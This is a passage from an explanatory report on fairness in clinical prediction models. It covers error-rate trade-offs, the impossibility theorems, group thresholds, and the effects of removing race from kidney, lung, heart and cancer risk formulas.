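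Newer models have the same problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a model that had learned from X-rays and their reports without disease labels. On 666 Stanford images labelled by radiologists, its accuracy for the conditions compared was similar to or better than that of three other radiologists. But its missed-case rates differed more between groups than theirs did. The model and the three radiologists read the same images, so prevalence alone does not explain the model's larger gaps, although the radiologists may in effect have used different thresholds. With so few images, the figures for groups such as Black women are uncertain.

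A similar problem appeared in an algorithm that combines several sources of information to help diagnose autism. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* reports that the algorithm systematically underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups, whereas the original diagnostic measures had overdiagnosed children. The researchers think the algorithm failed some fairness tests because autism was so common in their sample.

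### Three ways to impose equality

Developers can act before, during or after training. Before training, they can *reweight* the data so that each group has the same total influence on the model. In the intensive care data described earlier, where 71% of patients were White and 9% Black, each Black patient would count almost eight times as much as a White patient. Reweighting helps if the model fits the smaller group badly, but it would not help the invented model, which already estimates risk correctly in both groups.

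During training, developers can add a *penalty* for differences between groups, so that the model minimises:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The gap might be the difference between the groups' average scores among patients with the outcome, plus the same difference among patients without it. In the invented example, the average score among patients with the outcome is 31% in A and 24% in B, and among the others it is 17% and 9%. The penalty has no effect when λ is zero, and increasing λ makes the gap smaller but the predictions less accurate. A variant trains a second model to predict each patient's group from the score and the outcome, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds of penalty could achieve equalised odds, but only by making the model worse for every group.

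The third way leaves the model alone and gives each group its own *threshold*. Hardt and colleagues set out a procedure that amounts to this:

1. Take records that show each patient's group and outcome. For every possible threshold, calculate sensitivity and the false positive rate in each group. Plotting one against the other gives the group's ROC curve.
2. Look for a pair of rates that every group can reach, usually with different thresholds. Equal opportunity needs only sensitivity to match, so suitable thresholds exist whenever the curves are continuous.
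3. If the curves do not meet at a useful point, use chance. Within a group, flag everyone above a higher threshold, nobody below a lower one and a random share of the patients in between.
4. Among the pairs that every group can now reach, choose the one with the best balance of missed cases and false alarms.
5. When a new patient arrives, look up the patient's group and apply its rule.

The invented model has only two levels of risk, so a hospital can flag nobody, the high band or everyone. The groups' rates match only if it flags nobody or everyone, so it has to use chance. If a false alarm costs a quarter as much as a true positive is worth, as a 20% threshold implies, the best rule is this:

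| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-band patients flagged | 409 of 500, at random | all 200 |
| Low-band patients flagged | none | 174 of 800, at random |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 33% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 21% |

The hospital would leave 91 high-risk patients in A unflagged and flag 174 low-risk patients in B. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want equal underdiagnosis rates but doubt that it is ethical to achieve them by making a model work worse for one group.

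At each false positive rate, the group with the lowest ROC curve limits the sensitivity that all groups can share. This limit creates the incentive Hardt and colleagues describe. With the blood test for B, the hospital could give both groups A's original sensitivity of 87.5% at A's original false positive rate.

Group thresholds also have practical problems. The software needs each patient's group as an input, which conflicts with leaving race out of the decision. Each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, so five racial groups, two sexes and five age bands would need 50. Many of the 50 groups would contain too few patients to set a threshold reliably.

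Roy and colleagues found that, on simulated patients, using a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, by an average of 28.5 percentage points. They measured the gap as the larger of two differences between groups, in sensitivity or in the false positive rate. Recalibrating the scores within each group narrowed the gap in only 19 runs, although it improved calibration more.

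### Why the criteria conflict

Recalibration is unreliable for this purpose because accurate risks and equal error rates are different goals. Simple arithmetic shows how they conflict. Suppose that a share *p* of a group's *N* patients have the outcome. The model correctly flags sensitivity × *pN* of them. For each of these true positives there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − *p*)*N* patients without the outcome gives:

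false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × sensitivity

The table applies this to the original invented model.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) | 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.250 | 0.11 ÷ 0.89 = 0.124 |
| (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV | 0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.857 | 0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.857 |
| Sensitivity | 0.875 | 0.636 |
| False positive rate (product of the three) | 0.406 | 0.146 |

Suppose another model had the same positive predictive value of 35% and a sensitivity of 80% in both groups. Its false positive rate would be 37% in A and 18% in B. A's false positive rate would be about twice B's at any shared sensitivity, because the odds of the outcome are about twice as high in A.

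Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. The score's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, equal predictive values made unequal error rates unavoidable.

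If an outcome is more common in one group than in another and a model has the same positive predictive value in both, its sensitivity and false positive rate cannot both be equal across the groups (Chouldechova's theorem). The one useful exception is a model whose alerts are never wrong, because its false positive rate is zero in every group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, which does not involve a threshold. They considered three conditions:

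- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in the groups. A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated group, the predicted risks add up to the number of cases, so the average score is *p*. If *x* is the average score among people with the outcome and *y* the average among the others, then:

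*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*, so *p* × (1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*) × *y*

If two groups have the same *x* and *y* but different values of *p*, this can be true for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. When the outcome is equally common in both groups, a score can meet all three conditions but does not do so automatically. Giving everyone the average risk would meet them, but such a score would be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the outcome is almost equally common in both groups. The theorem applies to clinicians' risk estimates as well as to software.

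Neither theorem implies that a calibrated score must have unequal error rates at every threshold. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with the outcome and 20% of patients without it in both A and B. The flagged patients then have a risk of 50% in A and 33% in B, and the unflagged patients have a risk of 6% and 3%. If the model reports exactly these risks, it is calibrated in each group and meets equalised odds with a single threshold of 20%. But it fails predictive parity, because half of the alerts in A are correct and only a third of those in B are.

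### Minimum standards and the worst-off group

Some researchers want to protect the group that a model serves worst without requiring equal error rates. One option is a minimum standard, such as a sensitivity of at least 80% in every group. The original invented model would fail this standard in B, and the hospital could correct that without changing anything for A. Without new information, the hospital would have to flag 360 low-band patients in B at random, which would find 18 more cases and add 342 false alarms. Using the blood test would meet the standard with only 74 more false alarms.

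Another option is *minimax fairness*, which selects the model whose highest error rate in any group is as low as possible:

chosen model = the model that minimises (the largest error in any group)

The lowest error achievable for the worst-performing group is usually unknown, so Zhang and colleagues call one model fairer than another if its worst-performing group has a lower error. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's view that social arrangements should do as much as possible for the people who are worst off.

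Under parity, but not under these criteria, a hospital can score better by harming the better-served group. In the invented example, it could achieve equal opportunity by missing more cases in A until sensitivity there also fell to 63.6%. The worst-off group would be no better off, and a minimum standard of 80% would still not be met. Parity also does not measure how well the model performs overall. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, an earlier version of their review, that the gap between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 is the same size as the gap between 0.70 and 0.60, but may mean something very different for patients. They recommend a minimum acceptable performance for every group.

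A minimum standard also permits a model to work better for a disadvantaged group, which would be unfair under parity. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, defend such models because they could reduce existing inequalities in health. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) argues that differences in performance need ethical scrutiny even when they favour a disadvantaged group, though it accepts that some matter more than others.

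Zhang and colleagues note that the impossibility theorems do not apply to minimax fairness, but developers still have to choose which error to minimise. If they count only missed cases, a model that flags everyone scores best, so they must also decide how much weight to give false alarms. A minimum standard requires the same choices, and someone also has to decide where to set it.

The worst-off group can also be a poor guide to what needs fixing. A small group may appear to do worst by chance, and in other cases the task is harder for that group. The chest X-ray models had their lowest AUROCs in older people, whose other illnesses may make the images more difficult to interpret. If little can improve predictions for the worst-off group, minimax fairness gives developers no reason to improve them for anyone else. Zhang and colleagues therefore also recommend choosing a model for which no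 group could do better without another doing worse.

Training a model to help the worst-off group is harder than defining the goal. One method, GroupDRO, repeatedly increases the weight of the groups that the model currently fits worst. Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods on chest X-rays, and none, including GroupDRO, did better for the worst group than simply balancing the data. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) reports that for rare findings on chest X-rays, the choice of training method, GroupDRO included, did not fully determine which cases a model missed. Taking the threshold into account reduced misses in some groups, but many remained.

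## What happened when race was removed

Hospitals and medical societies have been removing race from formulas they already use, but the movement, which KFF described in November 2026, is far from complete. In March 2025, 42 risk calculators, 15 medicines, five devices, five laboratory results and one treatment recommendation still took race or ethnicity into account, according to *Is the patient Black?*, an article published by The Markup (Durham, 2025).

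Progress also varies by region. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia have dropped race from four tools, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) lists the tools as the kidney equation, the lung function test, the calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean and guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy. A coalition in New York moved more slowly. Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare* reports that eight institutions chose to change their lung tests, but five were still planning the change in 2024. The institutions that chose the birth calculator found that their staff seldom used it, but race still often influenced how doctors counselled women about labour after a caesarean.

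The evidence on whether removing race helps the patients it was meant to help is strongest for kidneys, where researchers have counted actual transplants. For lungs and hearts, they have mostly calculated whose results would change, and for cancer they have compared experimental models.

### Kidney transplants

On 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American waiting lists, banned kidney function equations that include race. A second policy, meant to make up for past delays, began on 5 January 2023 (both dates are from Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). It required hospitals to check the old laboratory results of every Black candidate on their lists, find when the candidate would have qualified without the race factor, and credit the lost time. Waiting time largely determines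 who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor.

Suppose a Black man had a creatinine of 3.60 in March 2019, when he was 50, and 3.85 in January 2021. The 2009 equation put his kidney function at more than 21 on the first date, above the cut-off of 20, so he qualified only on the second. The 2021 equation gives 19.7 for the first date, so he gains 22 months.

A national study led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 had received waiting-time credit by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, but the average was 2.4 (51,061 years in total) because some people gained much more than the median. Of those with credit, 7,484 received a kidney during the study, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from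 a race-based kidney test* (2026).

That figure overstates the effect of the policy, since many of these people would have received a kidney anyway. Khazanchi's team therefore used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a rate before and after a change. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month, but so did the rate among everyone else, so the decline doesn't mean that Black candidates were falling behind other candidates again.

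Two further results suggest that the credits caused the rise. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports that rates rose both for Black patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined afterwards. HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in transplants from living donors, who usually give a kidney to someone they have chosen. A general improvement in care for Black patients would probably have increased living-donor transplants too.

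Kidneys are scarce, so moving one person up the list moves someone else down. If every extra transplant had used a kidney that would otherwise have gone to another candidate, the other candidates' transplant rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The study estimated that it rose by 0.6, which was not significantly different from zero. The total number of transplants was growing at the time, which may have hidden a small loss. White patients still had the highest transplant rate.

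Local counts give very different impressions of how many patients benefited, mainly because they cover different periods.

| | Patients credited or moved up | Received a kidney | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21,119 | 7,484 (35%) | by June 2025 |
| Twelve Philadelphia-area systems | 721 | 63 (9%) | during 2023 |
| Two Philadelphia hospitals | 405 | 122 (30%) | reported in October 2025 |

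The last row comes from Durham, who interviewed the doctor in charge of kidney care at the two hospitals. The doctor thought the 122 patients would eventually have had transplants without the credit, perhaps a year or two later. Durham also describes Jazmin Evans, a doctoral student who had spent four years on dialysis. Evans learned of the policy from a letter in March 2023. The hospital raised her waiting time to about eight years, and she received a kidney that July.

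Most Black candidates gained no waiting time. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*, describes research by Jesse Schold in which 32% of Black candidates' listings gained time, with wide variation between transplant centres. Some of the other candidates were not entitled to any, because their kidneys failed before anyone diagnosed the disease or because the old equation had not delayed them. Others could not prove that it had. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital. By April 2024, 109 had received credit, and 104 had not because the necessary laboratory results were missing. Another 26 already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

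The remedy therefore works best for people who had regular blood tests years ago. Schold suspects that they often had better access to care. The remedy also does nothing for anyone who died before joining the list, and Durham found no database with a count of these people.

The rise in transplants doesn't show that the old equation wrongly delayed people, because moving them up a queue gets them kidneys sooner either way. Whether the credit repaid them for a wrongful delay or gave them a preference depends on whether the race factor was justified, and Black participants in the study by Hsu and colleagues did have better measured kidney function at the same creatinine. The transplant data do show that a health system can identify many of the people affected by a formula and compensate them without a detectable loss to others.

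### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out in total and how much in the first second. Doctors compare the result with the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades they also adjusted for race. Durham puts the usual reduction in expected capacity at 10 to 15% for Black people and 4 to 6% for Asian people, which makes a low result look closer to normal. In 2022 the international Global Lung Function Initiative published equations that effectively average the racial groups together. The American Thoracic Society recommends them, and Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* reports that its own hospitals and those of the University of California, San Francisco, have adopted them.

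Removing race from lung-function equations can help and harm the same person. Suppose that a Black veteran blows out 2.45 litres in the first second. The race-neutral equation expects 3.6 litres, so he scores 68%. A race-adjusted equation that lowers the expected value by 12% gives him 77%. Under the American rules for veterans, switching to the race-neutral equation would raise his disability rating from 10% to 30%, with higher payments. It would also disqualify him from becoming a firefighter, because the fire service's medical standard excludes anyone below 70%.

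In 2024, researchers projected the national effect by applying the 2012 race-specific equations and the new race-neutral ones to the same survey data. The switch would change whether about 12.5 million Americans are classified as having impaired breathing. The table gives the net changes for Black and White people.

| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
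| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting figures cover adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, most of whom will never apply to a fire service. Removing race would have moved Black and Asian candidates on the 2020 lung transplant list forward by an average of 21 places, but shortened their expected wait by only about four days.

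Hospital data show the same pattern. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, a study of 8,431 patients, the new equations raised the share of Black patients classified as having a restrictive impairment (lungs that hold too little air) from 26.8% to 37.5%. The share among White patients fell from 22.6% to 18.0%.

It is unclear which results are right. In the 2024 analysis, the old and new equations predicted symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well. At the usual cut-off, the new equations correctly identified more of the Black people who later became ill or died, but also raised more false alarms. Among White and Hispanic people, they identified fewer such cases and raised fewer false alarms. In effect, changing the equation moved the decision threshold for each group and left the ranking of patients almost unchanged.

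The strongest evidence for the race-neutral equations comes from children. *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis* found that the race-specific equation missed reduced lung function in 39% of Black children when the race-neutral equation was used as the standard. That comparison alone is circular, since it assumes that the race-neutral equation is correct. But among Black children with asthma symptoms, the race-neutral equation also identified reduced lung function in 2.5 to 4 times as many as the race-specific equation did. This shows higher sensitivity, though any equation that labels more children as impaired will find more of those with asthma.

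*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* draws the opposite conclusion from similar data. Models of lung volume fit worse without race, and the paper takes this as a sign that some of the new findings in Black people are overdiagnosis. But a good fit to people who seem healthy is not decisive. If bad air or poor housing has reduced lung capacity in one group without causing obvious disease, the damage will count as normal in an equation fitted to that group.

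Surgeons use lung tests to judge how much lung a patient can safely lose, so a lower score can mean that a patient isn't offered an operation. Scientific American describes an experiment with hypothetical cases, in which doctors who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend the more invasive and more effective operation for Black patients with lung tumours. If the old scores were too high, some Black patients have had operations that were riskier than their surgeons realised, and the new caution may protect future patients. If the old scores were right, the new ones will deny some patients a better chance of a cure. The experiment recorded only recommendations, so it could not show which of these would happen.

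### Statins

Taking race out of the heart equations had a different effect, because the older equations tended to give Black people higher risk estimates, and a higher estimate leads to treatment. *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk estimates* compared the 2013 equations with PREVENT in a national sample of 3,785 adults. With PREVENT, the average estimated ten-year risk fell from 8.0% to 4.3%. Among Black adults it fell from 10.9% to 5.1%, the largest drop of any racial group.

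Diao, Shi and colleagues estimated in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (2024) that if doctors kept the old treatment threshold of 7.5%, the number of adults taking statins or eligible for them would drop by 14.3 million. The share would fall by 9.9 percentage points among Black adults and 8.0 among White adults. They projected that the reductions in statin and blood pressure treatment together would lead to 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

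One answer is to lower the threshold, but this does not help every group equally. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, tested this on the records of 36,430 primary care patients in Nashville who were not taking a statin. Compared with the old equations, PREVENT with a threshold of 7.5% reduced eligibility by a similar proportion overall (78%) and among Black patients (81%). With a threshold of 3%, eligibility was 33% higher among White patients but 5% lower among Black patients.

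In 2026, the American cholesterol guideline adopted PREVENT, as Khan and Eaton explain in a summary for clinicians, and lowered the thresholds for recommending statins. Its stronger recommendation starts at a ten-year risk of 5%. Its weaker recommendation starts at 3% and also covers people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10% or whose LDL cholesterol is moderately high. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared this guideline with the previous one, using survey data on 24,199 adults. The table shows how the share of each group taking statins or recommended for them changed.

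| Group | Stronger recommendation only | Weaker recommendation included |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −4.3 points | +6.2 points |
| White | −1.5 points | +12.5 points |
| Hispanic | −1.1 points | +12.1 points |
| Asian | −0.9 points | +11.0 points |

Under the stronger recommendation, the new equations removed 10.4 million people from statin eligibility and the lower threshold restored 7.4 million, a net loss of 3.0 million. Including the weaker recommendation changes this to a net gain of 20.8 million. A separate analysis similarly found 21.5 million people newly eligible, mostly younger and at lower risk (American College of Cardiology's *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* (2026)). In both of Diao and colleagues' counts, Black adults did worst relative to the other groups.

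Diao and colleagues think the loss of the race term is the likely reason, but none of these studies isolates its effect. PREVENT also uses newer data, adds kidney function, and lowers the estimates for everyone. To measure the effect of race alone, someone would have to fit PREVENT twice to the same data, once with race and once without.

Nearly all the Nashville patients had a value for the neighbourhood deprivation index that PREVENT offers in place of race. Wright and colleagues found that including the index lowered risk estimates only for patients who were not Black. This narrowed the gap between groups, but Black patients still had the largest fall in estimated risk.

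Losing a statin recommendation harms people only if they needed the drug. The 2013 equations often overestimated risk, and statins occasionally cause muscle problems or diabetes. If PREVENT is accurate for Black adults, the old equations led to statin recommendations for many people who had little to gain. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* cites a test on over 361,000 patients in which PREVENT was well calibrated across racial and ethnic groups. But Wright and colleagues cite another test, in a long-running multi-ethnic study, in which PREVENT underestimated risk in White, Black and Hispanic people.

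Most people who lose a treatment recommendation are near the threshold, where the benefits and harms of treatment are nearly equal, so the average loss per person is small even if PREVENT somewhat underestimates risk. The larger problem may be that Black patients who qualify for statins are already less likely to take them. Changing the formula will not correct this disparity, and could worsen it if doctors treat a lower score as a reason not to investigate further.

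### Cancer recurrence

Sara Khor and colleagues directly compared models with and without race, which the heart studies did not do. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) used the records of 4,230 patients in southern California who had surgery for bowel cancer between 2008 and 2013. The models estimated the chance that the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could offer more scans and visits to patients at higher risk. The cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

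One model left out race and ethnicity, while another included them and let their effect vary with cancer stage. The researchers fitted each model to four-fifths of the patients and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every patient received a prediction from a model fitted without their data. They set the threshold at 5% because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary scan.

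| | Missed cases, without race | Missed cases, with race | False positive rate, without race | False positive rate, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Removing race barely changed the overall rate of missed cases, which was 7.2% without it and 7.3% with it. But the model missed recurrences in about ten fewer White patients and about ten more patients from the other groups. Without race, the model on average overestimated risk for White patients and underestimated it for the others, so White patients got more of the scans, including more of the unnecessary ones.

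Calibration was also worst for Black patients when the model left out race. Their calibration slope was 1.51, meaning the model overestimated risk in low-risk Black patients and underestimated it in high-risk ones. Including race brought the slope to 1.09, close to the ideal of 1.

These percentages are based on small numbers of patients. About 61 people in the Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander group had a recurrence, so 10.0% and 1.6% correspond to six missed cases and one. The confidence intervals overlap in every group.

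Other measures also complicate the case for including race. The model without race ranked Black patients by risk slightly more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.76. Its net benefit, as a percentage of the highest possible, was better for Black patients (72.5% against 70.9%) and White patients (62.7% against 60.4%). The model with race had a higher net benefit for Hispanic patients (66.2% against 65.2%) and for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (67.5% against 65.7%). For Hispanic patients, though, giving everyone the extra scans had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than any of the models.

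The researchers also tried using race more extensively, by fitting a separate model for each group. This brought the missed-case rates within about one percentage point of each other, but the AUROC fell to 0.68 for Hispanic patients and for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, probably because each model was trained on too few cases.

### When a model can work out a patient's race

Removing race changed the predictions in that study because the remaining inputs, such as the stage of the cancer and the number of affected lymph nodes, are weak indicators of a patient's race. The same was true of Zink and colleagues' screening model, whose inputs included age, smoking, past colonoscopies and whether people ate vegetables every day. A model that uses the whole record has much more information that could indicate a patient's race.

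Medical images contain a lot of information about race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models that predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Obvious explanations did not account for these results; body mass index alone, for example, predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55.

In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), Adam, Yang and colleagues deleted explicit references to race from clinical notes. Models could still identify patients' race from the edited notes, but human experts could not do so accurately. A hospital therefore can't confirm that notes are free of racial information by asking staff to read them. In a simulation, models trained on the edited notes still reproduced biased treatment decisions.

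Ordinary data fields can also reveal race. The Californian health system in the cancer study inferred some patients' race and ethnicity from their preferred language, so a model that kept the language field would keep part of the information the developers had deleted. Combinations of laboratory results can reveal race too. For example, a mismatch between creatinine and cystatin C gives a model information about race, because only creatinine differs by race at the same kidney function.

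However, a model does not necessarily use everything that could be inferred from its inputs. It is trained only to predict the label. Inferring race improves those predictions if Black and White patients with the same blood pressure, age and test results have different recorded risks, whether the difference comes from illness or from the way doctors recorded it. Training does not favor inferring race if their recorded risks are the same.

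The earlier example of unequal diagnosis shows that a gap in predictions can remain after group membership is removed from the inputs. In that example, 20% of each group was ill. A model given each patient's group predicted average risks of 18% and 10%, and a model without any such information predicted 14% for everyone. If the other inputs identify the group correctly for 90% of patients, the model will predict 17.2% for those who appear to belong to the first group and 10.8% for those who appear to belong to the second. The average predictions for the true groups are then 16.6% and 11.4%. Removing group membership has narrowed the gap from 8 points to about 5, but the model still underestimates illness among the patients whom doctors underdiagnose.

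Finding out whether a real model does this is difficult. Researchers often train a second model to predict race from the internal values that a disease model computes. If the second model succeeds, those values contain information about race, but Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that this does not establish that the first model used the information to predict disease. Researchers can also change the race stated in a record and run the disease model again, but this test can miss the model's use of race because it leaves all the indirect clues in place.

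A more useful check is to retrain the model without the suspect inputs and compare the predictions for each group before and after, ideally against an outcome that doctors recorded equally well for everyone. If the predictions barely change, either the model did not need the racial information in those inputs or other inputs also supply it. If they change, the developer still has to decide whether the lost information was about illness or about unequal care.

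### When a higher score helps and when it hurts

The effect of removing race on Black patients depended on what a high or low score led to.

| Decision | Black patients' score without race | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the kidney transplant list | Lower kidney function | Earlier access to a transplant |
| Veterans' disability payments | Lower lung function | More money |
| Firefighting | Lower lung function | Fewer people qualify |
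| Surgery for lung cancer | Lower lung function | Doctors more hesitant to operate |
| Statins | Lower heart risk | Fewer recommendations, relative to other groups |
| Scans after bowel cancer | Lower risk of recurrence for many | Fewer scans and slightly more missed cases |

In the first two rows, a worse-looking result qualifies the patient for something they want. In the next two, it disqualifies them from a job or an operation. Statins and scans go to people at higher risk, so patients whose scores fall lose access to them. Vyas and colleagues found that race terms raised some scores and lowered others. Because the effect of a higher or lower score also depends on the decision it informs, there is no general answer to whether removing race terms helps patients.

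A hospital can predict much of this before it changes a formula by listing every decision that uses the score and working out which patients would cross each threshold. The list has to be complete. For example, a clinic may adopt the new lung equation to diagnose disease earlier, but the same results also go to surgeons, employers and pension offices, who can have their own thresholds. Someone has to check whether each cut-off chosen for the old scores still makes sense for the new ones.

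## Whether equalising error rates helps patients, and which measures to report

Changing a formula's inputs moves some patients across a threshold as a side effect, but a hospital can also move them deliberately to equalise error rates. In the invented example, at a threshold of 20% risk, the model flags 87.5% of cases in group A but only 63.6% in group B. To equalise sensitivity, the hospital can flag more patients in B or fewer in A.

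### What closing the gap costs

Everyone in B's high band already gets a flag, so any extra flags have to go to the low band, where 5% of patients have the outcome and the model cannot distinguish them from the rest. Reaching 87.5% takes about 26 more true positives, so the hospital must flag 525 more low-band patients at random, and 499 of those flags are false alarms. A 20% threshold implies that four false alarms do as much harm as one true positive does good, so the 499 false alarms offset the benefit of about 125 true positives. Net benefit in B falls from 0.038 to −0.061, which is worse than having no model.

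The hospital could instead lower sensitivity in A to 63.6%, but this would leave 136 high-risk patients in A without a flag, about 48 of whom will have the outcome. Net benefit in A would fall from 0.094 to 0.068, and nobody in B would gain. The table also includes two earlier options, the best rule for equalised odds and the blood test that splits B's low band.

| Option | Sensitivity (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Net benefit in A | Net benefit in B |
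|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.5%, 63.6% | 40.6%, 14.6% | 0.094 | 0.038 |
| More flags in B | 87.5%, 87.5% | 40.6%, 70.6% | 0.094 | −0.061 |
| Fewer flags in A | 63.6%, 63.6% | 29.5%, 14.6% | 0.068 | 0.038 |
| Equalised odds | 72%, 72% | 33%, 33% | 0.077 | 0.005 |
| Blood test in B | 87.5%, 87.3% | 40.6%, 22.9% | 0.094 | 0.045 |

Only the blood test makes B better off, because it adds information about who will have the outcome. The other changes only redistribute errors. Critics call the reduction in A *levelling down*. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues proposed subgroup net benefit partly because of concerns that fairness methods do this in health care.

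Someone who cares most about missed cases might count each one as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Random flagging in B's low band does more good than harm only if a missed case is more than 19 times as bad. But a hospital that believed this would set a threshold below 5% for everyone and flag A's low band too. To flag low-risk patients in B but not in A, it has to weigh errors differently in the two groups. That may be defensible, for instance if a missed patient in B is less likely to be diagnosed later, but the hospital would need evidence for it.

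### When the record misses cases

These figures assume that the record is right about who is ill. Suppose again that B's low band contains 90 more cases that nobody diagnosed, so that its true risk is 16.25%. Suppose also that missed cases do more harm than before, so the hospital sets the threshold at 10% and a false alarm costs one-ninth of what a true positive is worth. The expected gain from flagging one low-band patient in B is then:

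according to the record: 0.05 − 0.95 ÷ 9 = −0.056

in reality: 0.1625 − 0.8375 ÷ 9 = +0.069

The 525 extra flags would now raise net benefit in B from 0.056 to 0.092. When tested against the record, net benefit would appear to fall to 0.026, so the hospital would have helped patients in B but would see harm in its own figures. The gain depends on the lower threshold as well as the missing diagnoses, because at a threshold of 20% each extra flag would still do slightly more harm than good.

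Even here, equalising sensitivity is a crude remedy. Given these risks, the hospital should flag all 800 low-band patients, which would raise net benefit to 0.111. People who disagree about equalising error rates may therefore disagree as much about the quality of patients' health records as about fairness.

### Fairness penalties in models trained on real records

The invented model already makes the best possible use of its inputs, but a real model may not. Training a real model to treat groups equally might therefore improve it for the group it fits worst. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested this on three databases. One covered 198,644 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, another held insurance claims for 8.1 million people admitted to hospital, and the third covered 26,170 intensive care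 patients in Boston.

The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. The researchers compared groups by age, sex, and race and ethnicity, giving 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute. For each combination, they trained a neural network without a fairness penalty, then others with penalties for departing from demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds. They tried each penalty at ten strengths.

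Without a penalty, performance differed between groups. For example, the Stanford readmission model had an AUROC of 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.66 for Black patients, although its average calibration error was small in each group. The penalties usually narrowed the gap they targeted, but one meant to give women and men equal opportunity in the readmission model widened the gap in scores from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at its highest setting. As the researchers strengthened the penalties for unequal opportunity or unequal odds, ranking got worse in almost every group, and calibration generally did too.

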